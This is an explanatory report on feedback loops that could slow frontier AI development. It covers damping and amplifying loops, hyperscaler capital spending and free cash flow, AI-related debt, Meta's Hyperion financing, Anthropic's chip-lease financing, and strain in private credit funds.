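# Financial and political feedback loops that could slow frontier AI development

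## What are the feedback loops that could make AI slow itself?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies, called labs, that build them. The labs and their suppliers need fast-growing sums of money from investors and lenders, and they need voters and officials to allow data centers to be built and models to be sold. AI affects these same people. For example, it can ruin a company that owes a lender money or eliminate a voter's job. A feedback loop exists when such effects change how fast the labs can build the next model.

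Some of these loops could slow AI down. This matters for forecasting because anyone who extends the recent growth in AI spending into the future is assuming that nothing AI does will interrupt it. In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, advised caution about extending a year or so of investment growth indefinitely.

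### From money to capability and back

The labs and the cloud companies that rent computers to them spend their money on chips, data centers and electricity. Together these provide compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI. Researchers use some of it to train models and some to run experiments, which lead to better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. More compute and better algorithms make models more capable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a forecasting model based on these two inputs, in which capability grows more slowly when compute growth slows.

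Capable models bring in revenue, and the hope of more revenue attracts money for the next round of models, but revenue alone does not cover the cost. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), used to pay for most of their data centers out of earnings. The University of Chicago's business school put the big hyperscalers' capital spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips at about $380 billion in 2025 (Chicago Booth, 2026). It expected that spending to roughly double in 2026 and exceed the cash their operations bring in.

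A model that writes good software gives its lab a product to sell, but it also threatens companies that depend on selling software. It may also frighten people, with or without good reason. Funding makes models more capable, and their capability then affects funding in several ways, some of which increase it and some of which reduce it.

### Damping and amplifying loops

In a damping loop, faster AI progress ends up slowing AI progress. Engineers call this negative feedback. A thermostat works this way, switching off the heating when the room gets warm. In an amplifying loop, or positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. "Positive" doesn't mean good here, and an amplifying loop can run downward as easily as upward. For example, the loop in which revenue pays for better models would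 run downward if weaker funding led to weaker models, and weaker models led to less revenue.

Suppose lenders withdraw $10 billion from AI, and the damage leads them to withdraw another $5 billion, then $2.5 billion, and so on. The withdrawals add up to $20 billion, twice the original shock. Engineers call the ratio of each change to the one before it the loop's gain, *g*, which here is one half. The total is the original shock multiplied by 1/(1 − *g*). With a gain of 1 or more, the losses keep mounting unless something outside the loop stops them. A damping loop has a negative gain. If the gain is minus one half, the first $10 billion withdrawal brings $5 billion back, which drives $2.5 billion out again, and the net loss settles at about $6.7 billion.

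A feedback loop is damping if it has an odd number of links where more of one thing means less of the next, and amplifying if that number is even.

Popular writing often uses "negative feedback loop" to mean a vicious circle, which is an amplifying loop. The best-known case is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) by CitriniResearch, a firm that analyzes the economy for investors. The essay is written as an imaginary memo from June 2028. In its scenario, better AI lets companies employ fewer people, workers spend less, the squeeze on profits pushes companies to buy more AI, and AI improves again. CitriniResearch called this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", and Fortune (2026) repeated the phrase while reporting a rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities. But a negative feedback loop is itself a brake, and this loop is amplifying because it has two reversing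 links (better AI means fewer workers, and lower profits mean more spending on AI). The wrong name could lead readers to think the essay describes AI slowing itself, when it describes AI speeding itself up while the economy around it shrinks.

Three damping loops could plausibly reach frontier AI:

1. **Disruption to credit.** AI takes business and jobs from borrowers, their loans go bad, and the lenders who lose money lend less to everyone, AI builders included.
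2. **Doubt to investor withdrawal.** Each advance calls for a bigger outlay on the next, costs run ahead of revenue, and investors who doubt that they will be repaid stop paying.
3. **Backlash to restriction.** People who dislike what AI does to their jobs, their electricity bills or their safety press officials to block data centers or limit models.

These loops can contain amplifying loops. Todd points out that a stock bubble can end without any obvious trigger, when buyers run out, prices slip, and the drop leads others to sell. Doubts about AI's costs may start the selling, but it can then continue without further news about AI.

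Outside shocks, such as a war or a rise in interest rates, can also take money away from AI, but AI does not cause them and they do not become more likely as models improve. A list of warning signs can easily mix these shocks with feedback loops. In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Storm (2026) names four signs for the AI boom: cash shortages at AI firms, a price war among them, strain among private lenders, and stagnation with inflation, which he attributes to US tariffs and the war on Iran. The cash shortages and price war arise within the industry, while the tariffs and the war on Iran are outside shocks.

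Rising interest rates are partly an outside pressure on AI development and partly a damping loop. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, one speaker noted that the rate on 30-year US government debt had recently reached 5.31%, the highest since 2007. Rebecca Patterson added that companies borrowing for the AI build-out compete with the government for lenders' money, which pushes rates up. To that extent, the build-out is raising its own borrowing costs, and that part of the rise belongs to a damping loop.

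### Shares, loans and the price of doubt

How a loss of confidence affects a builder depends on how it raised its money. Equity is a share of ownership, so shareholders gain if the company does well, but the company doesn't have to repay them if it does badly. Debt is a loan that the company must repay with interest on set dates, however the business performs.

A fall in share prices therefore does not by itself stop construction. In an exchange with readers, Todd noted that AI stocks could crash without investment falling much, since the hyperscalers' revenues tend not to swing with the economy. He added that this seemed less plausible than when he first wrote, because borrowing now pays for much more of the compute and capital spending has grown relative to revenue. Unlike a fall in share prices, a missed debt payment puts the borrower in default, and the lender may try to make up its loss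 elsewhere. Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* warns of a wave of defaults in a serious downturn. It argues that AI projects are so large that the debt is concentrated in a few of them, so trouble at a single project can do a lot of damage.

When lenders doubt a borrower, they charge a wider credit spread, which is the extra interest above a safe benchmark such as government debt. Analysts measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (The News International, December 2026) reported a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Over three months, spreads on data-center projects had widened by a median of 118 basis points. That would add $118 million a year to the interest on a new $10 billion loan. A project that has already borrowed at a fixed rate pays no more than before,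 so a wider spread raises the cost of the next data center rather than the one under construction.

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make in place of banks. The funds rarely trade these loans and disclose them only in part, so strain can build for some time before outsiders see it.

### Strength, delay and limits

A damping loop could exist and still delay the labs by only a week. The size of the effect depends on three properties.

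A loop's strength is how far funding falls for a given disturbance, and it varies a great deal between borrowers. In the Reuters figures, the same doubts widened the median spread on Oracle's bonds by 178 basis points, but the median for its richer rivals Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft by only 15. Oracle's debt is far larger than the cash it generates. A loop that works through credit could therefore be strong for some builders and barely noticeable for others.

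Delay is the time between the disturbance and the point when the labs have less compute than they otherwise would. Chips on order still arrive, and builders tend to finish a data center that is nearly complete. Todd described much of the growth in compute as already "baked in" by past investment, so a cut today might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances could have brought the money back. One reader had argued that a bust would slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, but after hearing this thought it less likely that lower investment and lower capability would reinforce each other. Whitfill and colleagues note that training a model also takes time, which adds a further lag after the chips arrive.

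A small example shows how much delay can matter. Suppose compute triples every year and an AI capability milestone needs nine times today's compute, so on trend it is two years away. A disturbance now might set off one of two loops. In the strong, slow loop, lenders pull back so hard that compute takes five years to triple, but the slowdown begins only after three years. In the weak, quick loop, compute takes two years to triple, and the slowdown begins after six months.

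| | Milestone due in 2 years | Milestone due in 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong loop, 3-year delay | on time | 8 years late |
| Weak loop, 6-month delay | 1.5 years late | 4.5 years late |

The strong loop does not delay the two-year milestone, because the labs reach it a year before the lost funding reduces their compute. In general, if a milestone was due in *T* years, the loop takes *d* years to affect compute, and each tripling then takes *k* years instead of one, the milestone comes (*T* − *d*) × (*k* − 1) years late, or on time if *T* is no greater than *d*.

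This delay starts at the disturbance, which may come later than today. That makes it especially hard for the disruption loop to slow AI in time, because lenders in that loop lose money only once AI is good enough to ruin their borrowers. By then, the milestones that worry people may be close.

The table also assumes that the slump lasts forever, which is why some of its numbers are so large. If growth returns to normal after two slow years, the eight years shrink to 1.6, and both figures for the weak loop shrink to one year. The results therefore depend heavily on what stops the loop or offsets it. A bust can itself offset some of the slowdown by making compute cheaper. In a reply under *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, the writer concedes that if demand slips and companies stop training models, the price of compute will slump, and the remaining research teams will have cheap chips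 for at least the three years or so that the chips last. CitriniResearch's scenario includes another limit, which comes from customers' budgets. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs fall while its AI budget quadruples, so spending by companies like this keeps funding the build-out even as the economy shrinks.

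Estimating when any of this would happen requires a timelines model, which gives a quantitative forecast of when AI will reach stated capabilities. Whitfill and colleagues' model forecasts time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their model leaves out software-only acceleration, the possibility that AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain fast progress without fast growth in compute. If that happens, a shortage of money would matter much less than the table suggests.

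### Two kinds of bust

AI funding could collapse because AI works or because it is unprofitable, and the headlines might look much the same in either case.

A disruption-driven bust happens when AI works so well that it damages the economy or the politics that its funding depends on. In CitriniResearch's scenario, investment funds have lent heavily against software companies, assuming that customers will renew their subscriptions every year. AI then lets the customers build the software themselves, and the loans start to default in mid-2027. This would cause a bust in AI funding only if the injured lenders also pulled back from data centers. The scenario doesn't include that step, and hyperscalers are still spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter as the economy sinks.

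A disappointment-driven bust happens when AI earns less than investors expected. Todd thought a sell-off might start if AI revenues merely failed to double in a year, and that this could happen even while the models kept improving, if businesses were slow to use them. Storm expects disappointment regardless, because he thinks AI's overall effect on productivity will be small. In *'We could hit a wall'* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader warns that trouble could spread through several debt markets at once if artificial general intelligence (AGI) fails to arrive on the expected schedule. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

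Defaults caused by disruption are evidence that AI is powerful, so the lost funding is the only reason to expect later milestones. Disappointment with AI, by contrast, may add a second reason, because the models could be improving more slowly than people had thought. That depends on the source of the disappointment, since slow adoption by customers is only weak evidence about how good the models are. Todd guessed that a 50% fall in AI stocks could push back his estimate of when AI transforms the world by perhaps a couple of years.

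The bond selloff of late 2026 looks more like disappointment. Reuters attributed it to worry that returns would not come fast enough to justify the borrowing, and it was worst for projects whose revenue is furthest in the future. Losses in private credit will be harder to interpret. Storm describes private credit lenders as overexposed to both software firms and AI data centers, so a single fund could lose money on its software loans because AI succeeded and on its data center loans because AI did not succeed soon enough.

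## Who pays for frontier AI, and how much comes from outside investors?

Investors and lenders can slow AI development only to the extent that its builders need their money, and until recently the largest builders needed little of it. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, found that the hyperscalers had historically carried much less debt than other US companies. It argued that they would now have to borrow far more, and their 2026 accounts support this.

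### What the hyperscalers spend and what they earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to the quarterly accounts added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, compared with about $380 billion for all five hyperscalers in 2025. The companies have told investors to expect another large increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

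Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine.

A company can be profitable and still have negative free cash flow. Meta's earnings beat forecasts in the same quarter, and *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) noted that it still held over $82 billion in cash and securities. But Meta has to cover the shortfall, and within days it offered about $35 billion of common and convertible preferred stock, as *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported. *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*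 (Hoffman, 2026) put the whole plan at $95 billion, including about $60 billion of new non-voting shares. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues had considered share sales a poor way to fund data centers because they are costly and dilute existing shareholders. Meta's decision to sell shares anyway suggests that it did not want to rely on borrowing alone.

The shortfall will probably grow before it shrinks. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages bond investments at Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Arete expected the four largest to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than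 their businesses generate. If that total starts in 2026, it is already too low, because this year's plans and Fitzgerald's figure for 2027 add up to nearly all of it.

According to Brill, hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) have risen by $323 billion. This is only partly reassuring, because EBITDA leaves out the cost of chips wearing out. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, and about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment. Much of the extra earnings will therefore have to go toward replacing equipment.

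### Who borrows, and against what

Worldwide AI-related borrowing reached $599 billion by late November 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion by October. The two counts use different definitions of AI debt, so each includes some debt that the other leaves out, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

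The hyperscalers' own bonds account for well under half of this. By Brill's figures, Amazon issued about $99 billion in 2026, Alphabet $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, while Microsoft issued none. The total, about $229 billion, is still far more than in earlier years. Chicago Booth put the hyperscalers' bond sales at about $120 billion in 2025 and an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024.

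Developers, chip-rental companies and vehicles that own a single project did much of the remaining borrowing. Chicago Booth estimated how much debt of each kind was outstanding in 2026:

| Kind of debt | Outstanding | What repays the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscaler bonds | $520 billion | The company's whole business |
| Project and data-center finance | $250 billion | Rent from the data center's tenant |
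| Private credit | $200 billion | Depends on the loan |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Payments from a pool of assets |
| Loans against chips | $35 billion | Customers who rent the chips, or a sale of the chips |

The total is a little under $1.1 trillion. Hyperscalers owe about half of it directly and could repay that debt from advertising or cloud revenue even if AI fell short of expectations. For most of the other half, lenders depend on a particular building, tenant or set of chips for repayment.

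The private credit figure is the weakest because it is an estimate. Aldasoro and colleagues also arrived at just over $200 billion, but they counted loans to any company that a commercial database filed under AI, "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech". They projected that the total would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Private lenders charged these borrowers 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Lenders were therefore treating AI companies as ordinary risks, even though shareholders were paying prices that assumed exceptional growth. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that one of the two groups may have been wrong.

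Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. They took out most of the loans secured by AI chips. Such a loan works like a mortgage, but chips don't hold their value for decades as a house does, because newer chips displace them every two or three years.

AI builders may also be approaching the limit of what bond buyers want to hold. AI-related borrowers sold less than 6% of the investment-grade bonds (those rating agencies consider fairly safe) issued by companies outside finance in 2023, and about 31% by 2026, according to Fed figures in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). Funds usually limit how much they lend to any one industry, so this share can't grow fivefold again.

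The AI labs' customers also pay for some of the build-out. Annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $47 billion in May 2026 at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and had passed $25 billion in February at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Together, these figures equal about a tenth of what four hyperscalers plan to spend this year, and the labs must also use this revenue to pay their staff and cover the cost of serving customers.

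### Promises that are not yet debt

A company can sign a lease for a data center years before it opens, but the lease normally goes on the company's balance sheet only when it begins. Chicago Booth reported that S&P Global Ratings found about $675 billion of leases that the hyperscalers had signed but not yet begun. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a similar estimate from the rating agency Moody's that $660 billion of the hyperscalers' $970 billion in lease commitments was not on their balance sheets.

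The Fed's count in November was much larger. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that seven companies had about $3 trillion of commitments that did not appear as debt. More than $1 trillion was leases that had yet to begin, and more than $2 trillion was guarantees and contracts. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. By comparison, the seven companies had a little over $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets in mid-2026, according to *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026).

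The $3 trillion can't simply be added to the debt. The Fed mostly did not discount the payments, so a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due next month. Some of the contracts are also orders for equipment or electricity, which will be counted as ordinary spending on delivery. These commitments make it harder for a hyperscaler to cut AI spending suddenly, because it would still owe the payments. They also tie up cash that it might otherwise have spent on the next generation of chips.

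### Meta's Hyperion campus

Van Nieuwerburgh uses Meta's Hyperion project to show how a company can have a data center built for it without reporting the debt. Hyperion is a campus of about 2 gigawatts under construction in Louisiana, at a cost of around $30 billion. Meta initially owned the whole project, then sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Debt therefore covers about 90% of the project, while Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital by book value.

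Beignet is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one transaction, owns the assets and owes the debt. Its lenders have no general claim on Meta. They depend on the rent, and Meta is the only tenant. Lenders would like a tenant who can't leave for twenty years, but Meta wanted the freedom to leave sooner in case its needs changed. The contract gives each side most of what it wanted:

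1. Meta takes five leases of four years each, one after another, from 2029 to 2049, when the debt falls due.
2. At each renewal, Meta may give up part or all of the campus.
3. If it does, the owners put that part up for sale.
4. If the sale brings in less than a minimum set in the contract, Meta pays the difference.

If the minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Meta can therefore leave every four years, but leaving would be expensive if the market for data centers had collapsed. This promise to make up the difference, called a residual value guarantee, is why S&P rated Beignet's debt A+, only one notch below Meta's own. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, describes the debt as a type of bond whose rating follows the tenant's.

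Under US accounting rules, Meta reports neither the later leases nor the guarantee as a liability, although it will have to honor one or the other. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor accepted this treatment but flagged it as a critical audit matter. Keeping the debt off its books raises Meta's costs, because Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the extra cost, which Meta bears through its rent, at over $5 billion over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it as a software company with few physical assets, and a higher share price is worth more to it than cheaper interest.

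The $30 billion for Hyperion probably doesn't include the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, with $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. At those prices, Hyperion would cost about $26 billion without equipment and $82 billion with it. This fits his finding that, across the industry, outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power while hyperscalers buy the equipment with their own money. If the lenders left, a hyperscaler could still afford chips but might lack the buildings and power to run them.

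### How Anthropic borrowed for chips it does not own

AI labs have no advertising business to draw on for funding, and Anthropic has no public credit rating. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an August 2026 case study by the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed account of how such a company pays for compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for US computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan.

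The larger part pays for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Anthropic signed a five-year lease for them with an SPV called AI XPV Platform, which buys the chips with borrowed money and repays its lenders from the rent. Investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, committed to lend the SPV $34.5 billion. They release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the chips arrive, so they never have much more on loan than the equipment they could seize is worth. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

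The debt comes in three layers, or tranches, with different rights:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom, which manufactures the chips, provides a vendor backstop, a supplier's promise to cover part of the lenders' loss if its customer stops paying. It does not lend any money itself. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. For example, if the SPV still owed $26 billion on the A tranches and $4 billion on B, and the chips sold for $10 billion, the A investors would receive all $10 billion plus the remaining $16 billion from Broadcom, and the B investors would get nothing. Broadcom's maximum exposure is reportedly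 $29 billion.

Broadcom takes this risk because it sells more chips if Anthropic can finance them, and the backstop lowers Anthropic's financing costs. The B investors charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors, which would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on what the backstop is worth, because A2 investors would accept a lower rate even without the backstop in return for being repaid first.

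The lenders were betting heavily on growth. By a rough calculation, repaying $34.5 billion in equal installments over five years at about 6% interest would cost roughly $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but about a sixth of it by May 2026.

Five project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centers for the chips, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent these buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to absorb part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease or pay a lump sum toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the developer. Lenders still receive 7.75% interest on the Lake Mariner debt,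 which Epoch AI attributes to risks such as construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

### Will money run short soon?

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. If investors would lend nearly $50 billion for Anthropic when it had $9 billion in revenue, they should lend much more now that it is larger. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first on a platform that could finance more than 20 gigawatts for several labs through 2028.

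The study came out on August 12, before the autumn sell-off in AI shares and bonds, but its conclusion has held up so far. AI borrowers raised $80 billion in November, more than in any other month of 2026 except June, so lenders were asking for higher interest but had not stopped lending. Higher interest alone would have little effect on a lab growing this fast. Reuters found that the median spread on data-center projects had risen by 1.18 percentage points. If the interest rate on a new financing package the size of Anthropic's chip deal were higher by the same amount, the extra interest would be about $400 million a year, under 1% of Anthropic's revenue in May.

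The November figure is less informative about weaker borrowers, because companies with investment-grade ratings did most of the borrowing. Brill has also noticed investors becoming choosier. They want faster repayment, stronger leases and finished buildings rather than construction sites. The preference for finished buildings is a problem for an industry that needs to fund new construction.

Epoch AI's case depends more on suppliers' credit than its conclusion suggests. Investors lent Anthropic only $4.5 billion, or 13% of the chip debt, without Broadcom's guarantee. At the same cost per gigawatt, chips for the platform's full 20 gigawatts would require almost $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would be guaranteeing about $600 billion if it backed the same share. Lenders seem unlikely to value a guarantee of that size from one chip company as highly as they valued the first $30 billion, especially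 since many of the labs whose debt it covered could get into trouble at the same time. To reach 20 gigawatts, the labs will probably need other companies to share the guarantees, or enough revenue that lenders stop asking for them.

Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in five months, and a few more years of on-time payments would give lenders a record to judge. But the availability of money would then depend on the labs' continued growth. Epoch AI's evidence is good for the next round or two of deals but much weaker for 2028.

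### How much growth would stop without outside money

Suppose that from January 2027 nobody would lend to AI builders, buy their new shares or build data centers for them. No one has published a direct estimate of the effect on compute, but we can make a rough one from the numbers above.

Fitzgerald puts the hyperscalers' 2027 capital spending at $1 trillion. Brill forecasts free cash flow of minus $200 billion, which implies that their operations would cover $800 billion of that spending. This is approximate because Brill also counts Oracle, which Fitzgerald leaves out. Other companies' projects add to the total. About $370 billion of the $599 billion in AI borrowing by late November 2026 was not hyperscaler bonds. Some of that refinanced old loans or paid for things other than compute, so the middle estimate assumes that $300 billion a year buys new compute. The share lost is then ($200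 billion + $300 billion) divided by ($1,000 billion + $300 billion), or 38%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers' planned spending | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Part they could not pay for themselves | $100 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| Other companies' spending with outside money | $150 billion | $300 billion | $450 billion |
| **New compute lost** | **22%** | **38%** | **52%** |

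The low estimate assumes that the hyperscalers fill half of their gap from savings or by cutting other projects. Amazon, for example, spent $79 billion in the third quarter, but only $51 billion of it on its cloud business. The low estimate also assumes that less than half of the other borrowing buys new compute. The high estimate starts from the Fed's larger debt count and subtracts $100 billion from the hyperscalers' operating cash, because labs that could no longer raise money would cut their payments for cloud computing. All three estimates assume that a dollar buys the same amount of compute whoever spends it, and that frontier AI loses the same share as AI in general.

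Other projections give similar results. Arete's figures imply that the four largest hyperscalers need outside capital for a third of their own spending. Morgan Stanley, which Van Nieuwerburgh cites, expected the hyperscalers' additional compute to require $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with more than half coming from outside capital.

Total compute could still grow after a 38% loss of new compute, because the remaining $800 billion would buy a large number of chips. But on the same assumptions, the industry spent about $1,030 billion in 2026, so spending would fall by 22% instead of rising by 26%.

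If each dollar also bought 29% more compute than the year before, the industry would add about as much compute in 2027 as it did in 2026. Total compute would then grow by a steady amount each year, whereas continuing the recent trend would require each year's addition to be much larger than the last.

Losing outside funding would also affect developers unevenly. Alphabet, which develops its own frontier models, paid for about 82% of its third-quarter capital spending with cash from its operations. Anthropic relied on outside lenders to finance the chips and data centers in Epoch AI's study. Without those lenders, it could expand only as fast as its revenue or a richer partner allowed.

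## Could AI's damage to other businesses and jobs cut off its own credit?

The private credit funds that finance AI have lent more than twice as much to software companies, whose products AI threatens to replace. KBRA's *Private Credit* counts $224 billion of software loans, 22% of the private debt that this rating agency assesses. Private debt funds managed about $2.6 trillion worldwide in 2025, according to *Money Manager Capitalism and the Growth and Spread of Ponzi Finance* (Tymoigne, 2026). If software has the same share of that total, the funds had lent about $570 billion to software companies, compared with roughly $200 billion to AI.

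Software loans are therefore a likely starting point for the damping loop through credit. If these loans lose value, the funds' investors may ask for their money back, which would leave the funds with less to lend to data centers. In 2026, the loans lost value and investors asked for their money back, but AI builders still borrowed more than twice as much as in 2025.

### How AI weakens a software loan

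Lenders liked software companies because customers signed contracts for several years and rarely left. In Citi's podcast *Private Credit* (April 2026), Michael Anderson, the bank's head of credit strategy, explained that lenders felt safe if a loan was only 40% or 50% of the borrower's value. But that value depends on what investors will pay for such companies. Suppose a fund lends $450 million to a software company worth $1 billion. If the market then halves the price of similar companies, the loan equals 90% of the borrower's value, even though the borrower has not lost a customer or missed a payment.

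Software companies' share prices fell sharply after investors began to worry about AI in late January 2026. The wider market also dipped in the last week of February, which Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed partly to CitriniResearch's fictional memo dated 2028. Investors can evidently lose confidence well before AI damages any borrower. By April, software loans that trade daily had fallen six to eight cents, to about 90 cents on the dollar. Anderson took this as a sign of unease, since loans that investors expect to default would be much cheaper. Software shares had partly stabilized by then.

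Estimates of the private credit default rate differ by source. Citi put it at around 4.5% in April and expected it to reach 7%. The rating agency Fitch counted 6% for the twelve months to April, according to Bloomberg's *US Private Credit Defaults Hit New Record of 6% in April* (2026). In more than half of Fitch's cases, the borrower had postponed interest or begun paying it by taking on more debt, an arrangement called payment in kind. KBRA counts companies that have stopped paying or probably would have without substantial help from their owners or lenders. Its rate fell from 3.9% to 3.1% in the first quarter.

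AI explains little of this. Only three software companies defaulted in the year to January 2026, according to Fitch figures in the investment publication Funds Society, and the software default rate fell over that year. Consumer products had the highest default rate in April, at 11.1%. MSCI's *Stress in Private Credit Is Broader than Tech* (2026) found the largest change in health care, where lenders valued 7% of loans below 80 cents on the dollar at the end of 2025, up from 4.5% eighteen months earlier. KBRA considered energy prices, inflation and high interest rates a greater near-term danger to lenders than AI. A rise in defaults to Citi's 7% would therefore not show that AI was ruining borrowers.

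Software loans still looked healthy in October, when KSL's *Private credit roundup* carried a Reuters report on Blue Owl, Meta's partner in Hyperion. At one of Blue Owl's technology funds, median revenue growth among the fund's borrowers had held steady for four quarters. The fund had stopped counting interest as income on some software loans. These made up 0.1% of current value but 0.6% of what the fund originally paid, so it was valuing them at very roughly a sixth of their cost. Few software companies were failing, but lenders could lose most of their money on those that did.

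Steady results may not be enough to get a loan renewed. Both Anderson and Blue Owl's managers pointed to 2028, when many borrowers will need to extend their loans. A lender that grants a five-year extension may lose most of its money if AI takes the borrower's customers. If all goes well, it gets its money back but doesn't share in any profits from AI making the company more productive. Lenders could therefore refuse to renew a loan to a profitable company only because they can't tell what AI will do to it.

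### Investors ask for their money back

According to Tymoigne, about 80% of private debt funds are closed-end, so investors can't withdraw their money until the fund winds up. The withdrawals of 2026 hit a newer kind of fund that offers to buy back some of its shares every quarter, usually up to 5% of the total. These funds hold over $300 billion, according to *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* (Fang, Goldstein and Zeng, 2026). Many are business development companies (BDCs), a US type of fund that lends to private businesses.

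The asset manager PGIM linked the requests to alarming headlines about software loans. Requests at Blue Owl's two funds of this kind fell from a record $5.4 billion in the first quarter to $4.7 billion in the second and $4.2 billion in the third. Requests at Blackstone's $74.5 billion fund, the world's largest of its type, also fell late in the year, according to 中金在线's *黑石旗下750亿美元私人信用基金赎回请求回落 新份额销售依然滞后* (2026). The table shows the share of each fund that investors asked to sell back.

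| Fund | Previous quarter | Latest quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Owl Technology Income | 38.1% | 39% (Q3) |
| Blue Owl Credit Income | 18.8% | 16.8% (Q3) |
| Blackstone Private Credit | about 10% | about 9% (Q4) |
| Goldman Sachs GS Credit | 3.2% | 2% (Q3) |

These percentages overstate how many investors newly want to leave. Blackstone's fund will meet about 55% of its fourth-quarter requests, many of them from investors it had only partly repaid before, according to 金融界's *黑石私募信贷基金第四季度回购申请预估37亿美元 环比降13%* (2026). In the third quarter, investors asked to withdraw about 10% of the fund and could withdraw 5%. If everyone still waiting asked again, new requests in the fourth quarter made up only about 4% of the fund, which is below the cap. The technology fund, however, would need about two years at 5% a quarter to repay the investors who already want to leave.

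ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argues in *Private Credit Funds Are Working Precisely As Designed To* that withdrawal caps suit loans that are slow to turn into cash, and that there has been no run. Fang and colleagues disagree, finding that cash reserves and loan repayments can't cover 5% withdrawals quarter after quarter, and that new money dries up just when more investors want to leave. The funds then have to sell loans, borrow or delay payment, and the investors who stay bear the cost.

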